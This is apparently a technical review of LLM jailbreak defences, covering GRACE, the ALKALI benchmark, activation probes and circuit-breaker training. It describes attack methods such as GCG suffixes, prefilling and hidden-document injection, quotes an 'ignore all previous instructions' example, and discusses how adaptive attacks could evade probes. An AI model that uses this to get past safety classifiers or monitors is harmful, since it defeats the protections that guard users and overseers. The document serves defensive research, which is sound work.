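GRACE moved the centre of the jailbreak answers from 0.57 to 5.31 away from the safe centre, although the separation loss stops pushing them apart at a distance of 2. The merging loss probably caused most of this movement. Under DPO, the unsafe centre was 5.16 from the safe centre and the jailbreak centre only 0.57, so the two harmful centres must have been at least 4.59 apart. Treating the centres as a triplet gives a separation penalty of 1.43 and a merging penalty of at least 3.59. If the merging loss then pulls the jailbreak centre to within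 1 of the unsafe centre, and the unsafe centre stays where it was, the jailbreak centre ends up between 4.16 and 6.16 from the safe centre, a range that includes the reported 5.31.

The margin is an absolute distance, so its effect depends on the scale of the hidden states. If one model's hidden states are ten times as long as another's, a gap of 2 that is trivial in the first model may be large in the second. Khanna and colleagues report a single margin setting for all their models.

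GRACE also keeps the base model frozen, so the geometric losses can change only how much weight each layer gets in the average, not the hidden states.

### The preference loss

The remaining term is a version of DPO with a weaker tie to the reference model. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the harmful one under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. Then

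$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. (Khanna and colleagues write this factor as $\alpha$, the letter they also use for the layer weights.) With $\gamma = 1$ the loss is DPO with $\beta = 1$, and with $\gamma = 0$ the reference drops out.

Suppose the harmful answer is 55 times as likely as the safe one under the reference model, so that $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is about −4, and training has made the two equally likely, so that $\Delta_\theta = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$ the loss is only 0.02, and training nearly stops even though the harmful answer is still as likely as the safe one. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the loss is 0.13, and with $\gamma = 0$ it is 0.69. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore keeps the training signal stronger when the reference model favors harmful answers. Khanna and colleagues found that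 0.5 worked best, but they give no figures for the alternatives.

It is harder to tell what this loss applies to. In the full objective, Khanna and colleagues write $\pi_\theta(\tilde h \mid x)$, the probability of a pooled embedding. A language model assigns probabilities only to tokens, so a loss of this form needs an extra model that scores embeddings. In their FAQ, they mention an "alignment head" that replaces or augments the model's output layer, without describing its structure or size. In one appendix, they write the same loss with ordinary text in place of the embeddings. In another, they state that GRACE needs no extra decoders or classifier heads and adds only the layer weights. These accounts are incompatible, and the difference matters because a frozen model with no new head produces the same text as before training.

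### The ALKALI benchmark

To measure attack success, Khanna and colleagues assembled ALKALI, a set of 9,000 prompts from published work on attacks, sorted into 15 families. Only 2,700 are classed as jailbreaks. Another 3,000 are meant to take over the model's task, for example through instructions hidden in a document it reads, or to extract the developer's confidential instructions. The other 3,300 are meant to make the model less accurate or less consistent. These include 1,800 classed as dataset poisoning, a term that ordinarily refers to corrupting a model's training data rather than sending it a prompt.

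The ASR on ALKALI therefore mixes very different failures. Khanna and colleagues count an attack as successful if it gets past the model's refusal and elicits an answer that violates policy. They used keyword detection and a classifier to identify successful attacks, and people checked the ambiguous cases. The criterion suits a request for explosives, but it is unclear how it applies to a prompt designed to make a model misclassify a sentence.

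The benchmark's documentation also looks unfinished. For two of the degradation attacks, the example boxes still contain template text such as "Your prompt text here". The reference list credits an ASCII art attack to "John Doe and Jane Smith". These gaps count against the benchmark because Khanna and colleagues present it as one in which readers can trace every kind of attack to its source.

### Attack success under DPO and GRACE

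The DPO baseline fine-tunes Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B on preference pairs built from ALKALI prompts. GRACE was run on 17 open models against 12 types of attack, and the most detailed breakdown is for Vicuna-1.5, an open chat model.

| Model and training | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, DPO | 67.4 | 63.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, DPO | 65.1 | 61.7 | 3.4 | 5 |
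| Vicuna-1.5, GRACE | 64.8 | 38.7 | 26.1 | 40 |

Khanna and colleagues contradict themselves about the size of GRACE's effect. They call the 35 to 39% reduction absolute in one place, but their chart of the 17 models shows relative reductions, and an appendix gives "up to 30%". If a model's rate starts at 67.4%, a relative reduction of 35 to 39% leaves it at 41 to 44%, while an absolute reduction leaves it at 28 to 32%.

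The headline reduction of 35 to 39% is almost certainly relative. Vicuna's fall of 26 points is a relative fall of 40%, close to that range. Khanna and colleagues also write that GRACE outperforms DPO by a factor of six to eight, which matches the ratio of 35 to 39% to DPO's relative reduction of 5%. The "up to 30%" may be in points, since the largest fall in the Vicuna breakdown is 29 points, for jailbreaks. If the headline figures are relative, roughly two in five attacks still succeed against Vicuna after GRACE.

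The relative fall is between 38% and 42% in all nine categories of that breakdown. This uniformity is surprising, and Khanna and colleagues don't discuss it. Role-play jailbreaks, hidden instructions and poisoned datasets work in very different ways, so one would expect a defence against camouflage to help much more with some than with others.

The comparison with DPO is also uneven. GRACE trained on extra data for its geometric losses. Khanna and colleagues give no $\beta$, learning rate or number of pairs for the DPO runs, and they do not say whether those runs updated all the weights or only an adapter. There is no baseline with plain refusal fine-tuning, which Mou and colleagues found much more effective than DPO when both trained adapters. Khanna and colleagues claim that GRACE also beats a relaxed form of DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, but they report no attack success rates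 for either.

It is also unclear how new the test prompts were to the trained models. The jailbreak answers in the training triplets come from ALKALI, and the test uses all 9,000 of its prompts. Khanna and colleagues write that they trained on only some of the attack families and saw the same 35 to 39% reduction on the unseen ones, but they do not name the held-out families or report their results separately. They also stopped training when attack success levelled off. If they measured attack success on ALKALI, they chose the final model partly by its performance on the test set.

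Khanna and colleagues tested all the models on the same fixed prompts and ran no adaptive attack, such as a search for harmful answers whose pooled embeddings lie among the safe ones. They report no loss of performance on clean prompts, but give no numbers for this and no refusal rate on harmless requests.

### Cluster distances and a reversed score

The centre-to-centre distance of 5.31 means little without the size of the clusters, because two wide clouds can overlap even when their centres are far apart. Khanna and colleagues therefore define a score they call Density-Based Separation (DBS), the distance between two centres divided by the clusters' combined spread:

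$$\mathrm{DBS} = \frac{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2}{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster and $\sigma$ is the average distance of its points from that centre, so a higher score means better separation. Yet the paper reports that the DBS for safe and jailbreak answers falls from 2.51 under DPO to 0.27 under GRACE, and presents this as an improvement.

The numbers make sense if the reported score is the inverse, spread divided by distance. Multiplying it by the distance then gives the combined spread, which is 2.51 × 0.57 = 1.43 under DPO and 0.27 × 5.31 = 1.43 under GRACE. On this reading, the clusters are the same size under both methods, but their centres are about nine times as far apart under GRACE. With the formula as printed, the combined spread would be 0.23 under DPO and almost 20 under GRACE, the opposite of what GRACE is meant to achieve.

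The abbreviation probably caused the confusion. Borah and colleagues use DBS for the Davies–Bouldin score, an older measure that for two clusters divides spread by distance, so lower is better. The direction changes again in GRACE's ablation tests, where the full method's DBS of 3.81 is the best value. The inverse of 0.27 is 3.7, so the two results roughly agree. The reversal looks like a reporting error, and it does not undermine the claim that the clusters moved apart.

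The comparison between DPO and GRACE could also mislead because GRACE learns its layer weights by maximising this kind of separation, and those weights are then used to measure it. Khanna and colleagues do not specify which weights they used to plot the DPO model. If they averaged its layers evenly, part of the rise from 0.57 to 5.31 comes from the change in weighting.

### Whether the clusters reflect safety

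The safe answers come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the jailbreaks come from ALKALI. The unsafe answers come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web text that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. Khanna and colleagues give a question about the capital of Hungary as their safe example. Their jailbreak example is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, followed by a question about a school firewall.

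Texts like these differ in topic, length and format as well as in safety. Training can lower the separation loss by giving weight to layers that distinguish exam questions from role-play commands, whether or not those layers represent harm. A fair test would pair texts that differ only in whether they are harmful, as Jain and colleagues did when they combined the same tasks and objects into safe and unsafe prompts. Another useful control would check whether a harmless role-play prompt is embedded among the jailbreaks, which would show that the embedding has picked up the format.

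Topic can't explain everything, however, because under DPO the jailbreaks lay close to the MMLU answers despite the difference in subject, while the unsafe texts lay far away. Format may be part of the explanation, since exam questions and many jailbreaks both lead to a direct answer from an assistant, whereas a typical RealToxicityPrompts item is a fragment for the model to continue. If so, the DPO measurement is weaker evidence for camouflage than it appears.

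Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the classes from separate datasets may introduce confounding signals. Borah and colleagues built their benchmark similarly, with 5,000 safe prompts from MMLU and 5,000 unsafe ones from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. They argue that the texts within each class are related in meaning, which is enough for learning to separate the classes. They are right about separation, but this doesn't establish what the texts in each group have in common.

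### The vulnerability index

Khanna and colleagues also turn the geometry into a ranking of models, the Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI). With S, U and J for the safe, unsafe and jailbreak clusters, the raw index is

$$\mathrm{AVQI} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(S,U)} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(S,J)}\right) + \frac{1}{\mathrm{DI}},$$

where DI, the Dunn index, is the smallest distance between any two centres divided by the diameter of the widest cluster. Lower values are supposed to mean a safer model. With the inverted scores for the DPO model, the first part is (0.31 + 2.51)/2 = 1.41, and nearly all of it comes from the closeness of safe and jailbreak answers.

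The Dunn index conflicts with GRACE's merging loss, which draws the unsafe and jailbreak clusters together, because the index uses the smallest distance between any two of the three clusters. If merging brought the unsafe and jailbreak centres to within 0.1 of each other, the Dunn index would fall and the AVQI would rise, which is worse, unless the clusters shrank enough to compensate. Yet Khanna and colleagues report a much better AVQI once they add the merging loss. Either the clusters shrank enough, or the calculation differs from the formula.

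They then rescale the index so that the best of 21 models gets 0 and the worst gets 100. A score of 0 only means that the other 20 did worse, and adding a new model could change every model's score.

The more serious problem is that the ranking includes closed models. Khanna and colleagues rank GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini among the safest and GPT-3.5 among the most vulnerable. The index requires hidden states from every layer, but they used these models through the developers' public interfaces, which return text and not internal states. They do not explain how they obtained the values, so the closed models' scores cannot be relied on. For the 16 open models, they also show the separation and spread behind the index. They write that a high AVQI is associated with high attack success, but give no correlation coefficient.

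### Ablations without attack success rates

Khanna and colleagues removed parts of GRACE one at a time, which could show whether the geometry is responsible for the lower attack success. In their scores below, a higher DBS now means better separation.

| Version | DBS | AVQI |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 1.01 | not given |
| Preference and separation | 2.27 | 48.2 |
| All three losses, learned layer weights | 3.81 | 24.3 |
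| Final layer only | 1.12 | 58.1 |
| Plain average of layers 12 to 20 | 2.71 | 34.6 |

Each geometric loss improves the geometry, as expected, since it optimizes the geometry directly. The large gain from merging also fits the earlier calculation, in which pulling the jailbreaks towards the unsafe answers moved them away from the safe ones. The middle layers do much better than the last one, and learning the weights improves the results further.

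Khanna and colleagues report no attack success rate for any of these tests. The preference loss alone, with whatever head they trained, might produce most of the 35 to 39% reduction, or the separation and merging losses could produce nearly all of it. Running the benchmark on the versions they had already trained would distinguish between these possibilities with little extra work.

Anyone who rebuilds GRACE from the paper alone has to guess what the alignment head is and whether the preference loss scores embeddings or text. Khanna and colleagues link to an anonymous code repository in their abstract, and in an appendix they promise to release all code, configuration files and evaluation scripts on publication.

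## What can change when the base model is frozen

Many safety methods leave the base model frozen, but they differ greatly in what they can change. Some can only measure the model, some can block its answers, and others can change its hidden states without changing the original weights. GRACE also freezes the base model, and whether its training could have changed any of the tested models' output depends on what its alignment head is.

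### What each design trains

The table sorts designs by what training updates. Its second column covers the hidden states for a fixed text, because once a model writes a different word, its later hidden states differ anyway.

| What training updates | Hidden states for a fixed text | Text that reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling weights only | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Separate probe or classifier | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the system blocks the answer |
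| New output head | Unchanged | Can change |
| Adapter or learned edit inside the layers | Can change from the first altered layer upwards | Can change |
| All weights | Can change in every layer | Can change |

Where the loss applies is a separate question. Training only the pooling weights puts a loss on hidden states that it cannot alter. Representation fine-tuning does the reverse: its loss is on the output, but what it learns is a set of edits to hidden states. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced the method, defines its main version as

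$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. $Rh$ gives the hidden state's coordinates along those vectors, and $Wh+b$ gives the values that replace them. For example, if $R = (1, 0)$, $h = (2, 5)$ and $Wh+b = 7$, the edit changes only the first coordinate, and the new state is $(7, 5)$.

Training fits $R$, $W$ and $b$ by minimizing ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answer. The edits apply at chosen layers to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and they affect the output through the later layers.

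The method needed 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, and did better on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. The tests show that small edits can steer a frozen model's output, but none of them involved jailbreaks, so they don't show that such edits can make the model safer.

### A limit on pooling weights

Pooling weights are much less powerful. For two answers $a$ and $b$, let $\Delta_l$ be the difference between their token-averaged hidden states at layer $l$. The difference between their pooled embeddings is the weighted average of these layer differences:

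$$\tilde h_a - \tilde h_b = \sum_l \alpha_l \Delta_l.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\tilde h_a - \tilde h_b\|_2 \;\le\; \sum_l \alpha_l \|\Delta_l\|_2 \;\le\; \max_l \|\Delta_l\|_2.$$

The pooled distance can therefore never exceed the largest distance at any single layer.

If a model has two layers and the differences are (3, 0) and (0, 4), equal weights give a pooled difference of (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. Moving weight to the second layer brings the length close to 4, but no choice of weights can raise it above 4. If the separation loss has a margin of 5, the penalty therefore stays at 1 or more, however long training runs.

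Re-weighting can also reveal a separation that an even average hides. Suppose the differences between two answers are (3, 0) at one layer and (−3, 0) at another. Equal weights give a pooled distance of 0, and training that shifts nearly all the weight to one layer raises it to almost 3. The answers were already 3 apart at both layers, so the increase doesn't mean that training pushed them apart.

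The bound applies to the distance between the groups, but a score that divides this distance by their spread can be higher for a weighted average of the layers than for any single layer. Suppose two safe answers have the values 1 and −1 at the first layer and −1 and 1 at the second, while two jailbreak answers have 2 and 0 at the first layer and 0 and 2 at the second. The groups are interleaved at each layer, so no threshold separates them. When the two layers are averaged, both safe answers are at 0 and both jailbreak answers are at 1. Re-weighting the layers can therefore make the groups easier to tell apart, but it does so by combining information already in the frozen states.

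The bound also holds for the centres of clusters, since a centre is itself an average. This matters for the distance of 5.31 that Khanna and colleagues report between safe and jailbreak centres after GRACE. If the base model was frozen, at least one of its layers must already have held the two centres 5.31 or more apart. The jailbreaks were then never camouflaged at that layer, and GRACE found the separation rather than creating it. (The distance of 0.57 comes from a model trained with DPO, whose hidden states may differ from those of the model under GRACE.)

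### What GRACE might have trained

Khanna and colleagues measured attack success on generated text, sampling up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. New pooling weights cannot change that text. Random sampling cannot explain the fall of 26 percentage points in Vicuna's attack success rate either, because with 9,000 prompts the standard error of a rate near 65% is about half a percentage point. Either the scoring or some part of the system other than the pooling weights must have changed.

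One possibility is that the alignment head is a detector that scores the pooled embedding of an answer, and the system replaces flagged answers with a refusal. Attack success would then fall even though the model still wrote the harmful text. This would show that the frozen hidden states contain enough information to recognise harmful answers, and the natural comparison would be with other classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. The GRACE paper's FAQ counts against this reading, since it lists flagging answers by their embeddings as something developers could add during generation.

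The FAQ's description of the head as something that "replaces or augments" the original decoding layer suggests that it could instead be a new output layer. It would compute next-token scores from a mixture of layers, so the model could write refusals even though its hidden states were unchanged. A lower attack success rate would then be evidence of a better mapping from hidden states to tokens rather than a better geometry in the hidden states. But according to the same FAQ, GRACE leaves decoding "untouched". An output layer also needs a vector for every token as the model writes, and GRACE's average over an answer's tokens is available only once the answer is complete.

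The remaining possibility is that training also updated an adapter inside the layers. The paper does not declare one, and its use would contradict the paper's repeated statements that the base model is frozen. The separation and merging losses could have changed the hidden states only if training updated such an adapter, and the lower attack success rate would be evidence that reshaping those states makes a model safer only in that case.

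The published settings nevertheless give the adapter reading some support. Khanna and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.00003, which is typical for fine-tuning a model's own weights. With their optimiser, AdamW, each step usually changes a trained number by no more than about the learning rate. Three passes over 9,000 triplets in batches of 32 take about 850 steps, which could move each layer's number by about 0.025. Starting from equal weights, the largest layer weight would end up only about 5% above the smallest, yet the early layers have almost no weight in the published profile. A much larger training set or a separate learning rate for the layer weights could also explain this gap, but the paper lists neither.

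Anyone with the trained system could run the same text through the model before and after GRACE and compare the hidden states at each layer. If the hidden states differ, either the base model was not frozen or its internals were edited.

### Probes compared with circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested how much a detector can achieve without changing any hidden states, an approach they call harmfulness probing. They trained small classifiers on the same harmful and harmless examples they used for circuit breakers, their method of turning harmful hidden states away from their original direction. One classifier was linear and the other was an MLP with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They applied each classifier to the hidden state of every answer token, at layer 16 in Mistral-7B and at the last layer in Llama-3-8B. If the classifier flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and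 substituted a refusal.

To control for refusals of harmless requests, the team set each probe's threshold so that it blocked about as many of them as the model with circuit breakers refused. On Mistral, the probe blocked 3.6% and the model with circuit breakers refused 3.4%. On Llama-3, both rates were 6.2%. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Mistral: linear probe | MLP probe | Circuit breakers | Llama-3: linear probe | MLP probe | Circuit breakers |
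|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written prompts | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Automated jailbreak prompts (TAP-Transfer) | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Input embeddings | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

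Without either defence, the averages were 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama-3. The MLP probe therefore achieved about 96% of the circuit breakers' reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama-3, and on Mistral it did better than circuit breakers against two of the attacks. Most of the protection was available without changing the model's hidden states. This is also a reason for caution about GRACE, whose reported reduction is much smaller than this simple detector's, though it was measured on different attacks.

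The probes had an easier test than the circuit breakers, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker did not know about the probe, so GCG and the embedding attack searched only for inputs that made the original model comply. Against the circuit breakers, the same attacks ran on the altered model itself and could exploit any weakness that the new weights left. A search that also lowered the probe's score might have succeeded considerably more often.

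The probes may also have been weaker than necessary, since each read only one layer. On Mistral, they let through more answers to plain harmful requests than to hand-written jailbreaks, and Zou and colleagues do not explain why.

### Safety classifiers that read activations

Later probes read more layers and combine tokens more carefully. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system with which Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe takes the hidden states of all layers, joined end to end into one long vector. This lets it use a different direction at each layer. A linear probe on GRACE's pooled embedding could not do so, because it computes

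$$w \cdot \sum_l \alpha_l h_l = \sum_l (\alpha_l w)\cdot h_l ,$$

which uses the same direction $w$ everywhere and varies only its strength.

A probe that runs while the model generates text also needs a suitable loss, because each training label applies to a whole conversation and a harmful answer may open with harmless words. A loss that weighted every token equally would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score $z$ over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to $e^{z}$. Positions that the probe confidently scores as harmless then add little to the loss, but confident false alarms still add a lot.

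On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer. The threshold allowed the probe to block 0.1% of ordinary requests. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier that the team had fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The attacks were fixed, so this result does not show how well the probe alone would stop someone trying to evade it.

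In the deployed design, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to the fine-tuned classifier. The system then bases its decision on a combination of their scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's. In about 198,000 attempts, human testers found one serious vulnerability, which the team defines as an attack that extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack extracted detailed answers to all eight.

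Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, and if the finds were independent, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. The new system looks more robust, but a single vulnerability is too little data to measure by how much. The result also comes from the combination, so it does not establish what the probe would achieve alone.

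A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how it combines tokens. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged evenly over the tokens missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70.5% of known jailbreaks. The team's selected probe, which computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, missed 3.0% and 2.4% respectively. GRACE also averages evenly over tokens, so if its head is a detector, it could miss a short harmful passage in a long answer for the same reason.

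The selected probe did worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story. It missed 42.5% of these requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 20.7%. The rewriting did not use the probe's scores, so an adaptive attack, which would use them, could well do better. The DeepMind team concludes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

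A detector's output can also control the model's computation. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a system that estimates from each layer's hidden states how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak, and bypasses the layers where the estimate exceeds 0.7. This changes the later hidden states and the generated text without training the model. The system stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as well as refusals, and preserved the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Six disrupted answers per 100 harmless prompts is far too many for a public service.

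### Advantages of leaving the weights alone

If a probe does not flag an answer, the user receives exactly what the original model wrote. The probe therefore can't damage the model's knowledge, whereas full DPO damaged Mistral's in Mou and colleagues' experiment. It can do harm only through false alarms, whose rate a developer can measure and adjust with a single threshold. Learned edits and new output heads don't offer this guarantee, because they can change every answer even though the original weights stay the same.

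Probes also add little computation, since the model computes the hidden states anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When a new attack appears, a developer can retrain or replace the probe without changing the model, and can remove the probe if it causes problems.

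Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model, run it without the probe, and get the original answers, including harmful ones. A developer can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, which leaves no separate part to remove. This is a reason to change the hidden states themselves even when a probe scores almost as well.

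## Circuit breakers: moving harmful representations elsewhere

Circuit breakers build protection into a model's weights through a training method that Zou and colleagues call *representation rerouting*. They train an adapter that turns the model's hidden states on harmful text away from the direction they had in the original model. Theresulting states are of little use to later layers for continuing the harmful answer, so the model refuses or produces nonsense. DPO requires a safe answer paired with each harmful one, while rerouting requires only unpaired examples of harmful and ordinary text.

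### RMU and its random target

The method grew out of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. It pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards one random vector. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss, which in the notation used here is

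$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\|h_\theta - c\,u\|_2^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\|h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\|_2^2\big].$$

Here $h_\theta$ is a token's hidden state in the model under training, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is its hidden state in the original model. The vector $u$ has length 1 and stays fixed during training. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU draws the entries of $u$ from between 0 and 1, so they are all positive. The number $c$ sets the target's length, and the second term is a retain loss on harmless text.

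Suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is (6, 8). Two hazardous tokens with states (3, 0) and (0, 2) have squared distances of 73 and 72 from it. The first term reaches zero only when both states equal (6, 8) and are therefore identical. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also observes that RMU collapses the states of the text to be forgotten into a single point, but still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

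Other unlearning methods train on output probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU with one such method, NPO, which makes the unwanted text less probable and puts no loss on hidden states.

Zou and colleagues found that a fixed random target requires a lot of tuning of $c$. They also saw no need for a target, since moving a harmful state in almost any other direction can stop it from being useful for generating harmful text.

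### The harmful set and the retain set

A language model without safety training wrote the harmful examples, which are short requests and answers in many categories. The team discarded those whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed two changes to the training data because it already refuses most harmful requests. The team added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve the model's normal way of declining. They also removed the request from some harmful examples and kept only the answer. Including the request may put the model into a refusing state, but the training is meant to disrupt the states that occur after an attacker has got past the refusal.

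Dropping the request may also keep the two losses from conflicting. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so a harmful request has the same hidden states whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows it. If such requests appeared in both sets and both losses covered them, the losses would pull the same states in opposite directions.

### The loss, step by step

Each training step takes a batch of harmful text and a batch of retained text, and runs both through two copies of the model. One copy is frozen. The other has LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20, and only these adapters learn. At layers 10 and 20, training compares the two copies' hidden states, $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{cb}}$. On harmful text the loss is the cosine similarity, clipped at zero:

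$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{cb}})\big).$$

At the start of training, both copies produce the same hidden state, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. When the new state has turned by about 37 degrees, both are 0.8. At about 96 degrees, the cosine is −0.1, but the loss is clipped to 0, so its gradient is also 0. Without the clipping, training would keep turning the state until it pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

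On retained text the loss is the Euclidean distance between the two states:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{cb}}\|_2 .$$

If a state moves from (3, 4) to (3, 6), this loss is 2. If it moves to (6, 8), which has the same direction and twice the length, the loss is 5. The second change would not affect the cosine loss.

The weights of the two losses shift during training. At step $t$ of $T$ they are

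$$c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T},$$

and the total is $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$. For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. Nearly all the weight goes to rerouting at first, and by the last step both losses have a weight of 5. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5. A harmful state with a cosine of 0.8 and a retained state that has drifted by 2 then give a total of 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 2 = 11. With a cosine of −0.1, only the 5 from the retained state remains. The whole run takes 20 minutes on a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres.

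In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the directions at right angles to a given vector span 4,095 dimensions, and the rerouting loss does not specify which one to use. Zou and colleagues mention aiming for a refusal direction, or for the token that ends a text, as possible future work. Without such a target, the output is hard to predict. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reproduces two answers from a circuit-breaker model to plainly harmful requests. One is a polite refusal, and the other turns into repeated adverbs and stray punctuation within a few words.

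The loss only requires harmful states to point in a new direction, so the model can satisfy it without losing any information. For example, rotating every vector in a plane by 90 degrees gives each one a cosine of 0 with its original but preserves the distances between them. The knowledge behind the harmful states may therefore survive in a form that the upper layers can't use. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the method as training a model to erase bad representations, which is more than the loss requires.

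### The case for targeting internal states

An attacker can disguise a request for a bomb recipe in countless ways, but the recipe itself hardly varies. Zou and colleagues argue for rerouting on the grounds that the internal states from which the model writes the recipe do not depend on the attack used. If so, a developer need only cover a defined range of harmful outputs, not the far larger range of inputs that might elicit them. They add that a model writes an answer in many steps and the attacker has to keep control through all of them, so the defence has many chances to interrupt.

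Some evidence supports the premise. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that hidden states at the end of a user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a defence can act on that representation even after a jailbreak has worked.

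The same work criticises circuit breakers for treating refusal as the main safety-relevant representation, without separating it from harmfulness. This seems to misdescribe the training data, since the harmful set contains harmful answers, some without any request, and the refusals are in the retain set.

A more serious objection is to the word "independent", because rerouting acts on the states that the training texts produced and, with luck, on similar ones, while many other middle-layer states can lead to the same words. *Revisiting JBShield* cites attacks by Bailey and colleagues that obtained harmful answers while the model's activations were indistinguishable from benign ones, and that systematically bypassed leading defences of this kind. Harmful output therefore doesn't need one recognisable set of states, at least as far as those defences could measure. The weaker claim that most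 ordinary jailbreaks pass through similar states could still be true.

Zou and colleagues' own experiments also support the weaker claim. They divided the harmful data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against the others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. If all harmful text depended on the same states, training on any one category should have protected against the rest. The protection carried over more evenly on Mistral.

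### Results on HarmBench

The table compares the original models with their circuit-breaker versions and R2D2, a Mistral model trained against GCG. Attack success rates are percentages. The averages also cover plain requests and three attacks that the table leaves out.

| Test | Llama-3 original | Llama-3 circuit breakers | Mistral original | Mistral R2D2 | Mistral circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
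| Prompts rewritten by a model (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translated requests | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Edits to hidden states | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
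| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Circuit breakers reduce average attack success by 90% on Llama-3 and 87% on Mistral, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, hardly change. R2D2 does slightly better than circuit breakers on GCG, the attack it was trained against, but prefilling attacks still succeed against R2D2 almost half of the time. Circuit breakers were not trained on any attack, and they protect much more evenly across attacks.

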